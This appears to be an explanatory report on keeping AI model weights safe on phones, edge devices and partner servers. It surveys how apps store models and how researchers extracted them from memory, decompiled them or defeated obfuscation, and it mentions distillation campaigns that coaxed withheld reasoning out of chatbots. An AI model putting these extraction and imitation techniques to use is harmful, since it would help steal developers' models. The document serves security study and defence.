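# Protecting model weights on devices, at the edge and with partners

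## What changes when weights leave the developer's data centre

Protecting model weights outside the data centre means preventing other people from copying a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model that runs on machines its developer does not control. Such a model consists of an architecture and weights, which are numbers and make up most of the model. The architecture is the developer's plan of which calculations the model performs and in what order. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the model's answers are good, and the weights are the finished numbers.

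Developers of the largest models usually keep the weights on servers and sell only the models' answers. Other models run on a customer's phone, in a car or a drone, in a cloud company's data centre, or in the server room of a bank or a ministry. The holder is whoever physically controls the machine that stores the weights. Apple (2025) describes two language models (models that read and write text), one for the company's own servers and a smaller one, of roughly 3 billion weights, that runs on the customer's device. A model of that smaller size fits in a file that anyone can carry on a portable drive.

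A model's file size is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits each weight takes up. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, a model with 3 billion weights takes 6 GB. Developers shrink the file through quantization, which rounds each weight more coarsely so that it takes fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes 1.5 GB. At 2 bits, the precision for which Apple trained its on-device model, it takes 0.75 GB, about as much as a downloaded film. Real file sizes differ slightly because some parts of a model usually keep more bits per weight than the rest.

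To run the model, a machine needs the weights, the architecture, software that carries out the calculations, and enough memory and processing power. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model like Apple's uses nearly all of its weights for every new token, so the device keeps them in working memory while it answers. Most of the arithmetic runs on an accelerator, a graphics or neural processor built for it. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a model with 8 billion weights on a small test board. The ordinary processor took 164 seconds to work through a prompt of 512 tokens, and the board's neural processor did this kind of work 12.5 times as fast.

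### Why a copied file is a complete and permanent loss

The weights contain the results of what the developer spent on data, computing time and better methods. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it without restriction or monitoring. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, and an attacker might infer it from their structure. A phone that ships with a model already provides both, because it has to contain the architecture and be powerful enough to run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to the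 weights can also reveal some of the methods used to develop them.

The loss is permanent because copying leaves the original in place, every copy can produce further copies, and the developer cannot recall them. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. RAND adds that once a model is public, securing specific copies of it no longer has any value.

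If a million phones carry the same file, one owner who copies it and posts it online defeats the protection on all the others. A thief who keeps the copy private does less damage, and newer models will eventually make the old one less valuable, but the developer does not regain control in either case.

In a data centre, the size of the weights helps the defender somewhat. RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. A single terabyte is more than 1,300 times the 0.75 GB in the example. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has broken into a model server but cannot plug a memory stick into it, and so must send the weights out over the network. Under the paper's assumptions, a partial copy is worth far less than a full one, so a slow leak gives the defender time to respond. A phone's owner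 has physical access to the device and no time limit.

### Extraction and imitation

Extraction means obtaining the weights themselves from a file, memory or hardware. Imitation means training another model on the first model's answers, without obtaining its weights. This training is usually called distillation, and developers do it constantly with their own models. Apple, for example, distilled from a larger model during the last tenth of its on-device model's basic training.

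Unauthorised imitation of models can happen on a very large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to put more than 16 million exchanges through its Claude models, without taking any weights. Toner (2026) told the United States Senate judiciary committee that the American companies regarded such campaigns as a breach of contract, because they violated the terms of service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a later campaign in which the operators manipulated their conversations with OpenAI's models to extract the intermediate reasoning that the company withholds from answers. They did this without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

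An imitator gets only an approximation, strongest on the tasks he asked about, and still needs his own model and the computing power to train it. He also has to send his questions to the developer, who can study them and respond. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims, on early evidence, that new methods cut the data harvested in this way by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in an internal test, automated attackers' average success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% against an older model to 0.2% against a newer one with updated safeguards. Both results come from the companies that built the defences, and both concern models on servers. When the model runs on the holder's machine, the developer may never see the questions, so delivering the model makes imitation easier as well as making extraction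 possible.

The research literature uses these terms differently. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a "model extraction attack" as one that aims to replicate a target model's functionality, typically by sending it queries. Most of what it surveys is imitation by the definitions above, under which an attack is extraction only if the attacker obtains the developer's actual weights, by whatever route. Working out those weights from the model's answers alone would therefore count as extraction.

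### Weights in storage, in transit and in use

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, describes data as "at rest" in storage, "in transit" when crossing a network and "in use" during processing. Weights pass through all three states when a phone downloads them, stores them and loads them into memory to run the model.

Encryption protects weights well in storage and in transit. It uses a short secret number, called a key, to turn a file into what looks like noise, and only someone with the right key can recover the file. A 32-byte key is enough to encrypt all 0.75 GB of the example. During the download, the server and the phone agree on a temporary key, so an eavesdropper on the wireless network records what looks like noise. For the stored file, *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes an encrypted format for model weights. Its threat model assumes an adversary who can inspect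 and copy the whole file but lacks the keys, and it leaves the protection and distribution of the keys out of scope.

That condition is hard to meet on a phone. The device has to run the model, perhaps without a network connection, so the key has to reach a device that the adversary owns. The processor also needs the weights in unencrypted form to do its arithmetic. Wang and colleagues point out that some developers of existing apps encrypt their model files, but the decrypted weights remain at risk in memory while the model runs.

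On an unmodified phone, the operating system prevents apps from reading each other's files and memory, and prevents the owner from reading them too. Rooting an Android phone or jailbreaking an iPhone removes that restriction and gives the owner the system's own powers. (Jailbreaking a chatbot is different and means talking it out of its safety rules.) The owner can then open the private folder of a banking app, for example, or read the memory of an app that is running a model. *LoREnc* (2026), a proposal for encrypting parts of models, treats this access as normal for on-device models, which it describes as sitting in environments the user controls, where memory and files can readily be inspected.

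Servers have the same weakness, although fewer people can exploit it. *CloakLM* (2026) observes that common software for running models keeps the weights in the same large, unbroken stretches of memory and reads them repeatedly in a predictable order. An intruder who reaches that memory can therefore find the weights easily.

### Secure hardware and attestation

The main way to protect data in use is secure hardware, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a part of a chip whose memory and code the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. For example, a phone compares fingerprints inside the secure part and gives the app that requested the check only a yes or no. A model could in principle run there too and release only its answers, even on a rooted phone. On most devices, however, the accelerator is outside the secure part, and the model runs slowly without it.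 Unless the accelerator can also be protected, the developer must give up either secrecy or speed.

Some on-device designs give the accelerator only disguised weights and use secure hardware to correct the results. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) examines an attack on such designs that is hard to classify as either extraction or imitation. The attacker owns the device, runs it normally, and records each disguised version of the weights that appears outside the secure hardware. He combines these records with the public model the developer started from and at most 1% of the developer's task data to build a surrogate model, which is meant to perform nearly as well as the original. The attack resembles extraction because it uses data from the device's memory, but it also resembles imitation because the surrogate's weights may differ from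 the developer's. A good enough surrogate harms the developer about as much as theft of the original weights would.

A developer relying on secure hardware also needs to know from a distance that a machine really has it and is running the right program. The hardware can show this through attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running. *RFC 9334*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes how an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. One example is a bank whose computers will not transact with any machine that cannot show it is in sound condition. With weights, the relying party would be whoever releases the decryption key. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity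 agency, the signed statement contains a fingerprint of the program, details of the processor, and a signature that can be traced to the processor's manufacturer.

Confidential computing uses secure hardware to prevent a server's operator from reading the workload. The definition includes attestation, a check of these protections from outside the server. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) says that a server with the protections switched on but unchecked does not qualify. The document also acknowledges that attestation mostly describes the software's state at launch and will not reveal a later successful break-in.

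ANSSI points out that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise to withstand. *CloakLM* warns that someone who probes the hardware can recover unencrypted weights from an accelerator's memory even when confidential computing is on. The risk depends on who has the machine.

### Four kinds of holder

The table sets out typical cases. Revocation means ending a holder's ability to run a model after delivery.

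| | Phone owner | Captor of a vehicle or weapon | Cloud host | On-premises customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Often millions | One per machine, across a fleet; one capture is enough | A few large installations | One or a few per customer |
| Physical access | Complete and in private | Complete, possibly with a state laboratory | Complete for some staff, in guarded buildings | Complete, in the customer's own rooms |
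| Identifiability | An account at best | Sometimes a known state or group, rarely a person | A named company with staff records | A named organisation |
| Legal ties | Standard licence terms, hard to enforce | None that the developer can enforce | Negotiated contract, with audits and liability | Negotiated contract |
| Monitoring | Limited to what the device reports | Normally none after capture | Extensive, partly through the host's own systems | By agreement; none from outside if the machine has no network connection |
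| Updates | Yes, while the device goes online | Normally none after capture | Yes | Yes, if the customer installs them |
| Revocation | Possible for the app, useless against a copied file | Only if the machine erases its secrets in time | Possible by withholding keys or ending the contract | Possible through expiring keys, weak without a connection |

The phone owner and the captor differ in most ways, but both physically hold the device. An individual owner may have only modest tools, but the developer has to expect a few experts among millions of owners, and it takes only one of them to extract the weights. A captor needs to succeed with only one machine and has no contract to lose. In both cases, protecting the weights depends almost entirely on the device itself.

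Developers can use both technology and contracts to protect weights held by a cloud host. ANSSI considers confidential computing useful as an extra layer but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advises anyone who fears such attacks from the provider to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware with physical protection. A model developer that uses a cloud host therefore also relies on the host's reputation, liability and physical security to protect the weights.

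ANSSI's second suggestion works against the developer when a customer follows it. A ministry that distrusts the cloud buys its own servers and asks for the model to run there. This makes the ministry's documents safer, but it puts the developer's weights in a locked room that only the ministry can open.

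## How phone apps store the models they contain

Many phone apps contain small models that each do one job, such as finding a face in a camera image, reading the number on a bank card or suggesting the next word on a keyboard. The developer usually puts the model in the app package, the file a phone downloads from the app store. Anyone can download the same package to a computer and open it there, where the phone's barriers between apps do not apply.

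### Clear, encrypted and resistant to extraction

A model is stored in the clear if its file contains the weights in a form that ordinary software for running models can load. It is stored encrypted if the file is unreadable without a key. A model resists extraction if someone who controls the phone and runs the app still cannot obtain the weights with a stated set of tools and amount of effort. Inspecting the file shows whether it is encrypted, but testing resistance requires trying to extract the weights, and a failed attempt shows only that the method tried did not work.

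*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on model extraction, separates attacks on the app package from attacks on the device's memory. Encrypting the model file can stop an attack on the package, but not one on the memory of a running app. Obfuscation offers less protection than encryption. Removing readable labels, such as the names of layers, makes the model harder to understand but leaves the weights unencrypted and the file usable.

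*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a survey of Android apps, describes a malware detector that is harder to classify. Its developer left the model in the clear but encrypted the list of more than a thousand app features that the model takes as input. Someone who copied the file would have the weights but would not know which inputs to give the model. By the definition above, this model is in the clear, and extracting it takes no effort, although using it takes some. The researchers recovered the list while the app was running, so the encryption did not prevent reuse either.

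### How researchers find and test models

An Android app package is a compressed archive of code, program libraries, images and other files. Most developers run models with a framework, a ready-made library such as Google's TensorFlow Lite, rather than write their own software. Each framework leaves recognisable text in the package. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, searched for traces of 16 frameworks and then checked candidate files against the format each framework uses. File names do not always identify models. When Sun and colleagues examined 100 apps by hand, 24 followed no clear convention for naming their models.

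Such searches miss apps with unusual frameworks. In a test, Sun and colleagues' tool overlooked 30 of the 219 apps known to use machine learning, or 14%. The published rate is 6.8% because it is based on all 438 apps tested, half of which contained no machine learning. A search of packages also misses models that an app downloads after installation. The same survey found 109 apps that contained a machine-learning library but no model, presumably because they download one later.

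To detect encryption, Sun and colleagues measured each file's entropy, which depends on how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte. If *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes with value *i*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and it reaches its maximum of 8 when all the values are equally common. Encrypted data looks random and comes very close to 8, while unencrypted models in one large Chinese app store typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers counted a file as encrypted above 7.99, after excluding compressed files, which also score high. This threshold is strict for small files. Even perfectly random data cannot use 256 values evenly in a short file, and 8 KB of it, the smallest size the survey considered, would on average score about 7.98 and so count as unencrypted.

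Xu and colleagues used a looser test, counting a model as encrypted if its framework could not read the file. This test includes models in a developer's own format, which may not be encrypted.

To test whether encrypted models resisted extraction, Sun and colleagues ran apps on a phone they controlled, used the feature that needed the model, and looked for a decrypted copy in the app's memory. They then checked that the data they found was a valid model and corresponded to the encrypted file. They kept the method simple to represent a knowledgeable attacker without exceptional skill, and allowed two hours per app.

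### The Android surveys of 2018 to 2020

Xu and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories in September 2018, 16,500 apps in all. They found 211 that used deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered networks. These were 1.3% of the apps but had 11.9% of the downloads. The researchers extracted 176 models from 71 of the apps and determined how 120 models were stored. Of these, 23 (19.2%) were encrypted by the survey's loose definition, 24 were obfuscated but not encrypted, and 73 had neither protection.

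The figures probably understate how many developers protected their models. The researchers obtained no model from the other 140 apps, possibly because those models were better hidden or were downloaded separately. The 120 models also exclude those made for a framework from SenseTime, a Chinese supplier of face-recognition software, because the framework's format is not public. Sun and colleagues later found encrypted models in more than 79% of the apps that used this framework.

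Their own survey covered 46,753 apps, including those labelled as trending or new on Google Play and recently updated apps from two Chinese stores. They found 1,468 apps with on-device machine learning, of which 602 (41%) had no encrypted model.

| Store | Apps collected | Apps with on-device machine learning | Share of those with encrypted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
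| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |
| All three | 46,753 | 1,468 | 59% |

The 41% therefore mainly reflects Chinese apps, which made up 88% of the machine-learning apps in the sample. On Google Play, about three quarters of machine-learning apps left their models unencrypted.

The gap in encryption between the Chinese stores and Google Play almost disappears when each distinct model is counted only once. By that count, 26% of the models from the Chinese stores were encrypted, against 23% on Google Play. Many Chinese apps contained the same few encrypted models, licensed from suppliers such as SenseTime. One model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. The suppliers had encrypted these models, so the original gap doesn't show that Chinese app developers were much more careful.

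The survey's best-known result, that researchers could still extract models from 66% of the apps that protected them, is based on only 29 apps. Encrypted models appeared in 866 apps, and the researchers selected 82 for testing. They could trigger the machine-learning feature in 29 of these. The others often required a local phone number or bank account. The researchers recovered models from 18 of the 29, which is 62% rather than 66%. Those 18 are 22% of the 82 selected, but most of the remaining apps were never properly tested, so that figure is little evidence of how well the apps resist extraction.

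The sample was also not random. The researchers drew 23 of the 82 apps at random from Google Play, but chose the 59 Chinese apps for variety and for the popularity of their models. Choosing widely shared models made the results apply to more apps. The 18 recovered models appeared, with the same protection, in 347 apps, or 40% of the 866. Together with the 602 apps without encryption, that makes 949 apps, so about 65% of all the machine-learning apps in the survey contained a model that was either unencrypted or identical to one the researchers had extracted. This figure summarizes the danger better than the 66%, and it does not depend on how the untested apps would have fared.

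More encryption did not help much. One lending app encrypted two models separately, packed them together, then encrypted the package. Another encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. The researchers recovered the models from both apps.

### iPhone apps

Apple does not distribute app files as openly as the Android stores do, and researchers took longer to survey iPhone apps. For *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023), Hu, Huang and colleagues collected 2,907 iPhone apps up to September 2022 and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. That is 11.5% of the apps, but some were chosen because they were likely to contain models. The sample combined 2,312 top free apps with 205 found by searching for typical machine-learning features and 390 whose Android versions were already known to contain a model. Of the top free apps, 190 (8.2%) contained models.

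The study did not measure how many of the models were encrypted. It describes models in Core ML, Apple's framework, as "gray-box", meaning that an outsider can see some of the model but not its trained weights. Many people had taken this to mean that iPhone models were safer. The researchers challenged that belief by fooling ten Core ML models with manipulated inputs, but fooling a model is different from extracting it, so the result does not show that Core ML's weights are easy to obtain. Developers often use different models for iPhone and Android. If they use the same model for both and leave the Android copy unencrypted, an outsider can get the weights from that copy even if the iPhone version protects them.

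### Running a model without copying it

An attacker who can make an app run its model may not need a separate copy of the weights. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that locates the model in an app, isolates the code that runs it, and generates a script to operate that code. The researchers tested the tool on 1,511 Google Play apps with on-device machine learning, chosen by number of installations, and it succeeded with 1,250 (82.73%).

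The percentage refers to apps, although *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models from compiled programs, repeats it as a share of models. Because the scripts work by taking control of the app, the figure measures unauthorised use more directly than extraction. It does not mean that 82.73% of the models ran as independent files outside their apps, and it does not show how often the tool defeated encryption. If the apps resembled Sun and colleagues' Google Play sample, most of their models were already unencrypted.

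Encryption may keep a competitor from copying the weights, but the competitor can still use the model if the app will run it on any input they supply. That is bad for the developer, though a full copy would be more useful to the competitor, who could study it, modify it and build it into their own product.

### Larger and newer counts

The largest search is *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, a University of Luxembourg study by Li, Dang and colleagues. They went through 7,259,232 apps in AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps, and identified 56,682 that used AI, including apps that rely on a cloud service. Using the same entropy threshold of 7.99, they classified only 520 model files as encrypted, or 0.25%, which implies that they examined about 208,000 files.

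Sun and colleagues' figure of 59% is higher than the Luxembourg team's 0.25% partly because it counts apps rather than files. An app with one encrypted model and nine unencrypted ones can count as protected, although only a tenth of its model files are encrypted. But even among distinct models on Google Play, the earlier survey found 23% encrypted, about ninety times the Luxembourg figure. The archive contains many obscure apps, and the Luxembourg search also counted OpenCV, a general image-processing library that was not on the earlier survey's list. The two studies may therefore have counted different kinds of file as models. The Luxembourg team confirmed that 50 of the files it had flagged as encrypted were unreadable, but that check did not measure how many encrypted files it had missed. The 0.25% is weak evidence that protection has declined since 2020, especially as the study's yearly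 data on frameworks ends in 2021.

The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 200,000 Android apps that yielded 16,500 models. It reports that extraction from app packages succeeded for 48.81% of all models and 33.83% of distinct models. These second-hand numbers need checking, especially because 16,500 is also the number of apps in the survey by Xu and colleagues.

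Much recent work still relies on the old counts. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to mark on-device models so that their owners can recognise stolen copies, cites the 2018 data for the claim that most models lack protection. Wang and colleagues, who study language models on phones, also cite an earlier study for the claim that most apps leave their models completely unprotected. Sun and colleagues found this to be true of Google Play, but not of the three stores they surveyed combined.

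The older surveys are a poor guide to how apps store language models. The median model that Xu and colleagues extracted was 1.6 MB, and the average in Hu and colleagues' iPhone sample was 0.45 MB. The 0.75 GB language model in the previous section is more than 400 times the size of that median model. Developers have good reason to deliver a file that big separately from the app, where a survey of app packages would not find it.

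*LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) manually examined Android apps that use language models and recorded the models' types and vendors. *LM-Scout* (2025) found that 127 of 181 Android apps using language models did not properly prevent outsiders from accessing those models. That figure measures access to models, including those on servers, where an intruder can run up the developer's bill without obtaining any weights. There seems to be no comparable count yet of how apps store the weights of the language models they bundle.

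### What a copied model is worth

Storing a model unencrypted harms its developer only if the weights were secret. Li and colleagues compared the models in 23,466 apps with 90 public ones and found exact copies in 175 apps, or 0.7%. The true share of apps with public models must be higher, because the comparison covered only one public collection and any change to a file, including further training on the developer's own data, prevents an exact match. Language models may raise the share, since Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point to the phone-sized versions of Gemma 4, part of a model family that Google publishes openly. A survey would still list an app with an unmodified copy of a public model as unprotected, even though those weights were never secret.

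A separate problem is that the surveys cover popular apps, and results from these do not carry over to the typical app. Popular apps reach more people and may contain more valuable models, but their developers also have more money for security. The surveys do not clearly show which way this biases the results.

There is less evidence that companies use each other's models without permission than that they could. Most of the sharing that Sun and colleagues saw may be legitimate, because suppliers sell the same model to many customers. But they also found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same licence, including one licence that appeared in apps from 12 companies. They consider illegal use likely in these cases, though related companies or a shared contractor could explain some of them. The licence files were often unprotected, and a company that copies one can run the supplier's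 encrypted model in its own app without extracting the weights.

Sun and colleagues estimated that a thief could save $772,040 in development costs. Of this, $725,000 is a year's pay for five engineers, $9,000 is for labelling a collection of face images, and $38,040 is for storage and computing, roughly what it then cost to rent one suitable server continuously for a year. None of these figures come from a vendor's accounts, and the team size, which determines most of the total, is assumed. Sun and colleagues also mention losses in the millions but call their analysis of them subjective.

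If a model is for sale, its licence price is a better guide to what a thief would save than the cost of building it. Face++, a Chinese supplier, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices. A company that steals such a model instead of licensing it saves that fee. The supplier loses the fee only if the company would otherwise have paid it, but it may also lose other customers if the thief undercuts its prices.

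The researchers told 12 major vendors about the leaks and heard back from five. One had not known that its unencrypted models could leak, and another had not realised the losses a leak could cause. Two knew of the problem but had no practical solution, and one of those was waiting for hardware that could encrypt its models securely. The fifth already encrypted its models and began looking for stronger protection.

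## Hiding a model in software

A developer who cannot count on special hardware in customers' phones can still change the model file and the app that runs it. Software obfuscation changes a model or its code so that it still works but is harder to understand or reuse. An obfuscated model runs in its altered form, whereas an encrypted one must first be decrypted with a key. Compilation translates a model into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out directly. Developers compile models mainly for speed, but compiled models are also hard for people to read.

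### The methods on a two-layer network

A tiny network shows how each method works. It takes one number, *x*, and has two layers:

*h* = max(0, 2*x* + 1)

*y* = 3*h* − 4

The first layer multiplies *x* by 2, adds 1 and replaces a negative result with 0 to give *h*. The second multiplies *h* by 3 and subtracts 4 to give the answer, *y*. For *x* = 5, *h* is 11 and *y* is 29. The weights are 2, 1, 3 and −4. An ordinary model file lists them in a documented format, next to labels that identify each layer's type.

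Renaming replaces the labels with random strings, and the developer alters the app's software to match each string to its calculation. Rearranging adds layers or connections that appear in the file but do not affect the answer. The four weights are still in the file. A private file format stores them in an order that standard tools cannot read. Only the developer's own software can read it, but the app has to include that software.

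The developer can also move the weights into compiled code. The file then records only that *y* is some function *g*(*x*), and the four numbers are stored somewhere in the program.

Developers can encrypt a model instead of obfuscating it. *Protecting ML models running on edge devices and mobile apps*, a guide from the security company Cossack Labs, describes a server that encrypts each model with a separate key and sends the key in a form that only the requesting app can open. The app stores the model encrypted and decrypts it only to run it, at which point the decrypted weights are in memory. The app also has to contain the code that handles the key, and hiding that code requires obfuscation.

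### What obfuscation tools stop and what they cost

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, built a tool that automatically renames and rearranges parts of a model and moves its weights into compiled code. They tested it on ten small models in the TensorFlow Lite format. Before obfuscation, five existing analysis tools each succeeded on eight to ten of the models. Afterwards, none succeeded on any of them, and the models still gave the same answers. The model files shrank to a few kilobytes, but the software that ran them grew by more, so the total size increased by 3.2 to 59.8 MB.

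The five tools examined the models without observing them as they ran. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, describes an attack on running models. The attack records the weights as the app's software loads them for each calculation, and detects fake layers by disabling each layer in turn and checking whether the results change. It recovered 98.76% of the weights to within 0.0001, in 5 to 20 minutes per model.

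The same researchers then built DynaMO, a defence that never restores the original weights. In the example, the developer halves the first layer's weights to 1 and 0.5, and doubles the 3 in the second layer to 6. For *x* = 5, *h* is now 5.5, and *y* is 6 × 5.5 − 4 = 29, as before. DynaMO picks the factors and the pairs of layers at random. Many phone models also cap *h* at a maximum value. For these, DynaMO adds a layer that undoes the scaling and applies the cap again. The attack recovered only 52.52% of the weights against this defence.

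That result is a hard case for the definition of extraction, because the researchers counted a weight as recovered only if it matched the original. An attacker who copies 1, 0.5, 6 and −4, and knows how the layers connect, has a model that gives the same answers as the developer's. The developer shipped those numbers, so copying them is extraction even if the attacker never sees the originals. The defence made rebuilding the model harder, since the attack identified only 57.60% of the layer types, down from 98.39%. However, Zhou and colleagues tested only the attack they had designed for older tools, not one adapted to DynaMO.

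*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this scaling by splitting the factor that undoes it between the model and a user's key, so someone who copies only the file gets wrong answers. The design relies on authorised users following the rules and keeping their keys to themselves, which every phone owner is unlikely to do.

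*Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) presents CustomDLCoder, a tool that replaces the model file with a program written to run that one model. Developers can obfuscate this program like any other. The program also runs faster than the usual setup because it skips general-purpose steps such as interpreting a model file.

The table shows average changes compared with unprotected models, as measured by the tools' own developers. Phones use ARM processors, while x86 processors are common in desktop computers.

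| Tool | Running time or speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | 1.3% more time (x86) | 20% more |
| DynaMO | 4.0% more time (x86), 1.2% more (ARM) | 28% more |
| CustomDLCoder | 21.8% faster (x86), 24.3% faster (ARM) | 68.8% less (x86), 36.0% less (ARM) |

### Recovering models from compiled code

A decompiler turns machine code back into something closer to what the developer wrote. For a compiled model, the goal is a new model file that anyone can run and modify. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) reported scores above 98% on well-known image models. *NeuroDeX*, a paper on a later decompiler, retested the 2022 tool after removing examples that appeared in both its training and its test data. The 2022 tool then identified, on average, only 55% to 80% of the operations (the individual steps of a network), depending on the compiler and its settings.

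NeuroDeX tested its own decompiler on 96 programs compiled from 12 models with TVM and GLOW. The models had between about 60,000 and 138 million weights. The test assumed an attacker who had the program, could run it and could watch its memory, but knew nothing about the model's architecture. The attacker could run the program on any valid input, because these networks carry out the same operations whatever the input.

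NeuroDeX first uses a general-purpose decompiler to turn the machine code into rough source code. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, reads this code and helps identify each operation. NeuroDeX then runs the program, traces how results pass from one operation to the next, and copies the weights from memory.

For the 88 programs without quantized weights, NeuroDeX identified 99.22% of the operations in TVM programs and 97.62% in GLOW programs. After the researchers corrected the errors, some by hand, the rebuilt models gave the same answers as the originals on up to 500 test inputs each. In a timing test on four models, identifying the operations and their settings took between 41 and 305 seconds, excluding the initial decompilation and the final rebuilding.

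Results were weaker for the eight programs with quantized weights. The rebuilt models chose the same top category out of 1,000 as the compiled programs 72% of the time on average, and 26.4% in the worst case. Much of the loss came from converting whole-number weights back into decimals for use in standard software. An attacker who only wanted to run the model could probably keep the whole numbers, so the 72% may understate how much of the model an attacker could recover.

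NeuroDeX does not cover language models, citing the lack of a mature way to compile one into a self-contained program, because the usual software loads the weights from a separate file. CustomDLCoder's tests did include GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. But if a device stores a language model's weights in a separate file, a thief does not need a decompiler to extract them from the program.

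Developers could also obfuscate the compiled program to make the decompiled code much harder to read. The NeuroDeX team notes that model compilers have no built-in support for this and that it could slow the model down. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026) proposes disguising the program's arithmetic. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) reports that a new tool, VeilNN, blocked every direct extraction attack tried against it but only reduced the success of attacks that reconstruct a model from code.

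### Why software alone can only raise the cost

The attacks on running models succeed because the processor needs the weights in a form it can calculate with, and on the ordinary side of a device (everything outside the secure hardware), the holder can read whatever the processor reads. The holder can therefore obtain usable weights, and software alone can only make this harder. Even if these weights differ from the originals, they work in a copy of the app's code just as they do in the developer's app.

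Some apps refuse to run on a rooted phone or alongside analysis tools. These checks are software on the holder's phone, and Cossack Labs acknowledges that a persistent attacker can alter the app to get past them. *THEMIS* calls the theft of on-device models "theoretically unsolvable" without system-level protection such as secure hardware.

The extra work for an attacker can still be substantial. In a small pilot study for *THEMIS*, Sun and colleagues' method of copying models from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some copies lacked information about the model's inputs and outputs, and some apps used decryption functions that the method did not recognise.

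### Calculating with encrypted weights

The main objection to the first premise is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and whoever decrypts it gets the correct answer.

This is still extremely slow for language models. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 8 billion weights on an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre accelerator. An earlier system took 1,651.9 seconds to process 128 tokens of input. Theirs was 4.51 times as fast, taking about six minutes. That is roughly nine times as long per token as the ordinary processor on the small test board described earlier took to run an unencrypted model of the same size.

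Writing an answer takes even longer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds for each new token from a model of this size. At that rate, an answer of 270 tokens, or about 200 words, would take about seven and a half hours.

Both systems are also designed to hide a user's data from the company running the model, not to hide the weights from whoever holds them. To protect the weights, the developer would have to encrypt them, and the answers would then come out encrypted too. In *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025), even the choice of the next token remains encrypted. If the phone has the key to decrypt the answer, its owner can use the same key to decrypt the weights. If only the developer has the key, the phone must contact the developer for every answer, so the model no longer works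 offline.

The first premise therefore needs a qualification. A phone that produces readable answers by itself must contain usable weights or a means of decrypting them, and its owner can get at either one on the ordinary side.

### When a higher cost is enough

Protection does not have to be perfect if copying the model costs more than the copy is worth. Renaming layers will stop a rival who only tries free conversion tools, but it is much less likely to stop a company that would otherwise have to buy a licence. At the $145,000 annual salary assumed in the 2020 Android survey, two months of an engineer's time costs about $24,000, less than half the price of the cheapest annual licence for the face-recognition software mentioned earlier. The company pays for the extraction once and can then make as many copies as it likes.

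Automation also reduces the effort an attack takes. In the ModelObfuscator paper, Zhou and colleagues expected attackers to need considerable manual effort to understand the compiled code. NeuroDeX uses a language model for much of that work, and more capable models are more accurate. On three GLOW programs, GPT-4o mini identified only 31% to 37% of the operations, while GPT-4.1 identified about 98% to 100%.

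Delaying extraction helps more when the model loses its value quickly. If extraction takes two months and the developer replaces the model after three, the thief has one month to use the current version. The same delay matters little for a model that stays competitive for three years. Regular updates help more if the developer changes the obfuscation each time, because the attacker may then have to repeat some of the work.

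Obfuscation is most useful when each copy is worth little to anyone else. Cossack Labs describes an app that gives each customer a model tailored to that person's behaviour. Someone who extracts one gets only that customer's model, and would have to repeat the extraction on other phones to get the rest.

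## Keys bound to hardware and models run inside secure hardware

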